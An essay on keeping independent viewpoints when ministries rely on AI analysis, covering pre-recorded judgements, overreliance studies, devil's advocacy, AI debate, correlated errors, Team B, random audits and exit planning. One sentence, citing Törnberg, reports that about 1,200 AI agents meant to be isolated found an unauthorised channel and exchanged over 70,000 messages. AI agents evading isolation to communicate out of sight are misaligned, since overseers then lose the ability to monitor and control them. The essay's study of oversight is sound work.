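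People can have the power to change a decision without having a veto. Mushkani distinguishes a chance to speak from stronger rights, such as a right to pause a project or to receive an answer from a named decision-maker. The Energy Department's specialists recorded their dissent about Iraq's aluminium tubes, but it didn't change the intelligence estimate's main conclusions.

A ministry can check its own record to see whether it meets this condition. If a second analysis should change one decision in ten, the chance that it would change none of 50 decisions is about 0.5%. Fifty decisions without a change would therefore suggest that the analysis adds very little or that nobody is acting on it.

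## Arrangements that keep several viewpoints in use

Officials can trust a shared analysis too much, fail to notice that it is wrong, or know that it is wrong and be unable to replace it. A measure that addresses one of these failures may not address the others. For example, a contract that lets a ministry leave its supplier at a month's notice does not help if officials there haven't noticed that the supplier's analysis is wrong.

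### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's

People can limit their trust in an AI by writing down their own answer before they see the AI's. A flood engineer might record that the Terraces should come first, then open the model's ranking. The ministry then knows what its staff thought without the AI, so it won't mistake a repeat of the model's answer for a second opinion.

The record also makes trust measurable. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, nobody can tell how far a person relied on an AI without knowing what she would have decided alone. Suppose an official's final decisions match the system's in 97 cases out of 100. If her first answers already matched it in 95, she gave way in two of the five disagreements. If they matched it in only 70, she gave way in 27 out of 30. (Both figures assume that she never moved away from the system after agreeing with it.)

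Having experts record their own answer before they see the AI's only partly protects against its influence. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested this with pathologists, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples, then saw an AI's estimates and answered again. On average they moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate, so a pathologist who first said 20% would end near 40% if the AI's figure was 60%. They moved towards the AI's figure whether or not this made their estimate more accurate, and they moved further under time pressure.

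Recording confidence also helps. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which people's first answers differed from an AI's. The least confident people adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, and the most confident 35.9%. Only 27 people took part, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. If the pattern holds, an official who records a firm view is more likely to keep it when an AI disagrees, which is useful only if she has good reason to be confident.

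Some designs reduce overreliance on AI. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that Buçinca and colleagues achieved this, and that people rely less on an AI when checking its answer takes less effort than doing the task themselves. A summary that links each claim to a page of the evidence may therefore reduce overreliance more than a warning would. *First Impressions* (2026) cites work in which explanations with guided reflection reduced overreliance and made diabetes predictions more accurate.

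But people tend to dislike being slowed down. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. *Thinking Twice* (2026) tested ChatGPT's help with two well-known brain-teasers and let participants skip the unaided first attempt, on the principle that a nudge should be easy to avoid. But the officials who most want to defer to the AI would probably skip it most often. If the step is compulsory, busy staff may type anything, or open the AI's answer in another window. A ministry could check for this by looking at how long people spent on their first answers and whether those answers ever differed from the AI's.

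Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, recommends the same precaution among colleagues, with each reviewer's assessment recorded before the reviewers see one another's. Consulting several AIs can also add to the pressure on a person to conform. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) studies people who record a prediction and then read several AIs' advice in turn, and treats this pressure as a drawback to weigh against accuracy.

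### Disclosing where an analysis came from

Two departments may send a minister reports that agree because both used the same AI model and flood map. If each report carried a label naming the model, its version, the map and the main assumptions, the minister could see that the two reports amount to one source. Such labels could have helped American analysts when they received about a hundred reports based on a single defector's story about Iraq.

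Törnberg proposes spotting correlated errors by using records of which model produced each piece of work. There is some evidence that information about an analysis affects how people use it. *First Impressions* cites an experiment in which displaying a model's confidence helped people judge when to trust it.

Disclosure becomes a formality when every document carries the same sentence saying that staff may have used AI. Naming the model is not enough either, because two different models can rest on the same mistaken assumptions.

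### Assigned and genuine dissent

A group that trusts a shared analysis can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against it. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether this works as well as real disagreement. In an experiment she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), participants considered how much compensation to award in a case and learned that others shared their preference for a low sum. In some groups, another member argued for a high sum. Participants heard either that he believed this or that the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. His arguments were the same in both cases.

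In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) reported that the devil's advocate seemed mainly to prompt people to think of more support for their original view. In their follow-up, a minority who sincerely disagreed led people to produce more and better solutions than any of three kinds of devil's advocate did. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist (*Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*) that someone who truly believes something different stimulates other people's thinking in a way that role-play doesn't.

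*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) describes a similar result from an experiment with 201 employees and managers. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups looking only for evidence that supported their favourite option.

Devil's advocates can still help. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a review which found that people who heard one made better judgements than people who heard no dissent. Devil's advocacy and real disagreement can also work together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009), groups divided money between two options over several rounds. They were less inclined to persist with a losing choice if their members really disagreed and one of them also played devil's advocate.

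The most informative experiment tested whether disagreement helps even when everyone in the group is wrong. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose between four job candidates (*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, 2006). In most groups, each member received only part of the information, and the best candidate looked best only if the members pooled what they knew.

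| Members' views before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 7% |
| Disagreed, but nobody favoured the best candidate | 26% |
| Disagreed, and one member favoured the best candidate | 62% |

Groups with disagreement talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available facts, while groups without it talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. One group exchanged no facts and picked the candidate everyone already preferred. The benefit of disagreement is less certain when every member starts out wrong. In that case, about a quarter of the groups with disagreement succeeded (12 of 46), compared with 2 of 28 without it, and the difference only just reached statistical significance.

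This suggests that the flood ministry should invite an engineer who already doubts the model, preferably one who favours an option the model left out. The ministry could identify such people from sealed judgements. A devil's advocate is a reasonable substitute when everyone really agrees, but colleagues soon stop taking the objections seriously.

### AI that argues or mediates

Using an AI system as devil's advocate avoids the career risk an employee might face in that role. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chiang and colleagues gave groups a recommendation from one AI and objections from a language model. They found signs that groups relied on the recommendation more appropriately when the language model argued against it. Like Nemeth's advocates, the language model was assigned its role, but the study compared these groups with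 groups that had no such objector.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two copies of a model argue for different answers to a question about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. One debater was always defending the right answer. If two models argued over the wall and the Terraces, a minister might judge the debate well but never hear about another option, moving people out of the worst streets.

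*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of a Google DeepMind system on political questions in Britain. People wrote down their opinions, and the system drafted statements that the group might endorse, then revised them in response to the group's criticisms. Participants preferred its statements 56% of the time to those of human mediators, who were other participants, not professionals. Groups were less divided afterwards.

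Agreement of this kind helps a group that must act together, but it can work against pluralism. If a hundred councils used one system to draft their common positions, its wording could shape all of them. The researchers found that the revised statements took account of minority criticisms, which reduces this risk. A council could reduce it further by giving decision-makers the original opinions along with the joint statement.

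### Choosing a second analysis

A second analysis can catch errors that nobody has noticed, but it catches fewer if it tends to be wrong on the same questions as the first. Suppose a ministry faces 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given defence will hold, and its first analysis gets 200 of them wrong. An equally accurate second analysis with independent errors will get 20% of those 200, or 40, wrong too. It will disagree with the first on the other 160, so it catches 80% of the mistakes. If it instead gets 60% of those 200 wrong, it catches only 80 mistakes, or 40%.

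The second analysis will also raise false alarms, where the first was right. Suppose officials investigate every disagreement and settle three-quarters of them correctly.

| Second analysis | Mistakes caught | Mistakes missed | False alarms | Wrong after investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Wrong 20% of the time, independent | 160 | 40 | 160 | 120 |
| Wrong 20% of the time, shares errors | 80 | 120 | 80 | 160 |
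| Wrong 30% of the time, independent | 140 | 60 | 240 | 155 |

The supplier in the last row is less accurate than the one above it, but using it leaves the ministry with slightly fewer wrong answers. The ministry also has to investigate 380 disagreements instead of 160. When choosing a second supplier, it should therefore check how often each candidate is wrong on the cases the first supplier gets wrong, as well as how accurate the candidate is overall. It can test this by giving each candidate a mix of old cases that the first supplier got wrong and cases it got right. If the test included only the wrong ones, a supplier that contradicted everything would get a perfect score. The test will still miss errors that nobody has discovered.

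Törnberg suggests choosing AI reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different families of models. For a flood forecast, using a different map may matter more than using a different operator or model. The analyses also have to stay separate while they are under way. Törnberg recounts that in July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

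The gains in the table come from investigating the disagreements. If officials always sided with the first analysis, they would still get 200 answers wrong. They would do no better by tossing a coin whenever an equally accurate second analysis disagreed with the first. A second analysis is therefore worth buying only if the ministry has someone who can judge between the two.

### Team B

In 1976 the United States tried competing analysis of the strength and aims of the Soviet Union's nuclear forces. A board of outside advisers to the president thought the official estimates were too complacent, and it had some grounds. The official estimate in 1966 was that the Soviet Union would have between 800 and 1,200 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1976, but it had 1,601, according to the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history by Raymond Garthoff.

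George Bush, then director of the CIA, let three outside "B Teams" study the same data as the official analysts. Two examined technical questions, and *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), a report by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, found that they made a constructive contribution. The third, usually the one meant by "Team B", studied Soviet objectives. The committee concluded that drawing this team's members from one side of the debate had predetermined its findings. The agencies had also sent fairly junior specialists to argue against prestigious outsiders, and someone leaked one-sided accounts to the press.

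Three senators added their own views. Gary Hart thought the exercise was a political attempt to make the estimate bleaker, and pointed out that departments could already record dissents. Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that if the aim was to find out why past estimates had been wrong, it made sense to choose people who had disagreed with them. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had declined to say which side was right, and argued that nobody can judge the quality of an estimate without asking whether it is accurate.

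Later evidence largely settled Wallop's question. Team B forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had 235. Team B also said that the needs of the civilian economy were not holding back Soviet forces, although Soviet leaders had just slowed their military spending. When it found no evidence of a new Soviet method of detecting submarines, it treated the lack of evidence as ominous, much as analysts later did with Iraq. Garthoff judged that virtually all of Team B's criticisms were wrong. He had worked on CIA estimates and arms negotiations, so he was not neutral, but the bomber figures don't depend on his opinion. The official estimates also overstated Soviet strength. From 1978 to 1985, even their lowest forecasts of Soviet warheads were too high.

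The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still credits Team B with exposing "mirror-imaging", the habit of assuming that an adversary thinks as Americans do. That criticism is partly justified, because the low forecasts of the 1960s had assumed that Soviet leaders would settle for a force just large enough for deterrence. Team B could therefore be right that the official viewpoint had a gap but wrong about how to fill it. Both sides also argued about how threatening the Soviet Union would become, but within ten years it was weakening and seeking disarmament. Garthoff thought the government had needed a more imaginative "Team C".

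The committee still favoured competing estimates. It recommended broadly representative panels, and estimates in which the assumptions and evidence behind each interpretation are explicit. A flood ministry could apply this by choosing a second team to cover what the first leaves out, and by including more than one kind of critic.

### Random audits and unaided work

A second analysis can't reveal an error that it shares with the first. Random audits can, if the auditors go and look. They reach cases that the system would never have selected, such as the flood claims in a district where a model sent no inspectors. They also put a limit on how common an error can be. If auditors check n random cases and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below

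3 ÷ n

Finding no errors in 300 cases would suggest an error rate below 1%. Detecting an error that affects one street in 10,000 would need a different approach, such as asking residents.

Random audits can also show what would happen under another objective. The US tax agency, the IRS, audits some returns at random for research, and without these audits it would know little about what its usual selection misses. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), Elzayn and colleagues found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although it did not consider race when selecting returns. They then used the random audits to simulate other ways of choosing returns. In these simulations, selecting returns to find the most unpaid tax did not lead to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers, but focusing on wrongly claimed tax credits tended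 to.

An audit becomes a formality if managers replace awkward cases with easy ones, or if auditors see the system's answer before they check the case themselves. Auditors who rely on the ministry's own flood map will also miss any errors in it.

Some work should be kept free of AI so that someone can still recognise a wrong answer. Aviation offers evidence about what staff should practise. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation turned off. Their hand control had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising a failed instrument.

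For a ministry, the equivalent of that mental work is deciding what matters in the evidence. Officials who handle one consultation in ten without AI should draw up the list of themes themselves, rather than sort letters under headings that a model produced last year. The ministry could then run the AI on the same letters and compare the lists. If managers give the unaided team only small, uncontroversial consultations, the team will lose its skill even though it keeps its budget.

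### Keeping replacement possible

A further audit adds little when everyone already knows that a ministry's AI system is wrong. The ministry needs to be able to switch to another system, and it should prepare for this before signing the contract. It should keep its records, instructions and past results in a form that another system can read. The contract can require the supplier to help with the transfer and to keep the old system running at a fixed price in the meantime. These terms make switching easier, but a supplier can meet them by handing over a vast file that nobody outside the company understands. The ministry can check for this by asking another company to reproduce a few past decisions from the exported data.

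If an AI system's mandate expires after four years, its supporters must persuade the ministry to renew it, whereas normally its critics would have to persuade the ministry to drop it. Legislators have long used expiry dates, with mixed results. In 2001 the US Congress set expiry dates for 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The other two lapsed in 2020. An expiry date is least likely to matter if no replacement is ready, because the ministry would then have to renew the system or go without one.

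The ministry could test all these arrangements together by turning the AI system off for one week a year and having staff work with the alternative. Staff would find out which records they can't open, which tasks nobody remembers how to do, and which outputs nobody misses. British financial regulators already expect banks and insurers to plan how they would leave important outside suppliers, and to test those plans as far as possible. Evidence is lacking that such rehearsals prevent lock-in to one viewpoint. They may also reveal little if managers pick a quiet week and let staff finish the difficult work beforehand.

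### What current rules require

The European Union's AI Act concentrates on human oversight. It requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people in charge can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. For some uses of biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and access to benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

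These duties address excessive trust, though the trial with AI-trained doctors in Pakistan suggests that knowing about the problem does little to prevent it. They do much less about errors that many users share, since two people who check the same system's output are still relying on one analysis. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that the Act applies to particular uses of AI after developers have made the main design choices, and so does not sufficiently address who controls the underlying systems. A tool that ranks flood schemes for a minister would probably not count as high-risk under the Act.

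American federal guidance is strongest on replacing suppliers. In an April 2025 memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, the White House budget office tells agencies to protect themselves against vendor lock-in with contract terms such as those on knowledge transfer, data and model portability, and clear pricing. These terms make it easier to change supplier. But the memorandum doesn't require a second analysis, so an agency may never learn that it has a reason to change, and it could take the same data and categories to the next supplier.

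Britain's transparency records describe who owns and supplies a tool, how it works and how people use its output. A researcher could compare the records and find that several departments depend on one supplier. But publishing the records doesn't oblige anyone to look for errors or prepare a replacement.

### Which decisions warrant duplication

A council with three flood officers can't run rival teams, and a rule that required them would push it towards buying the cheapest certificate of compliance. Törnberg warns that strong incentives can produce superficial compliance of this kind. Some measures are easy for a small body. Writing down a judgement takes minutes, and councils can negotiate exit terms together.

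The earlier table gives a rough test of when a second analysis is worth its cost. An independent second analysis cut wrong decisions from 20% to 12%. If it costs £20,000 per decision, including the time spent on disagreements, it is worth buying when a wrong decision would cost more than £250,000 (20,000 ÷ 0.08). If the second analysis shares the first one's errors, wrong decisions fall only to 16%, and the threshold doubles to £500,000. In either case, a second analysis would easily be worth buying for a decision about a flood wall, but not for one about a small grant.

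The more severe a bottleneck is, in Jain and colleagues' sense, the more checking it also deserves, whatever the money involved. A model that can refuse someone a home needs more checking than one that reorders a waiting list by a few days. The case for duplication is stronger still when the decision is hard to reverse or a mistake would take years to show. For urgent decisions such as evacuations, a council can compare forecasts in advance, when it writes the emergency plan.

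Small bodies gain most when someone builds a second version of a resource they all share. If a hundred councils rely on one national flood map, a rival map costing £5 million would cost each of them £50,000, and they could use it for every scheme until it went out of date. The councils would still depend on only two maps, but if the maps differed about a street, the council would know to send an engineer there.
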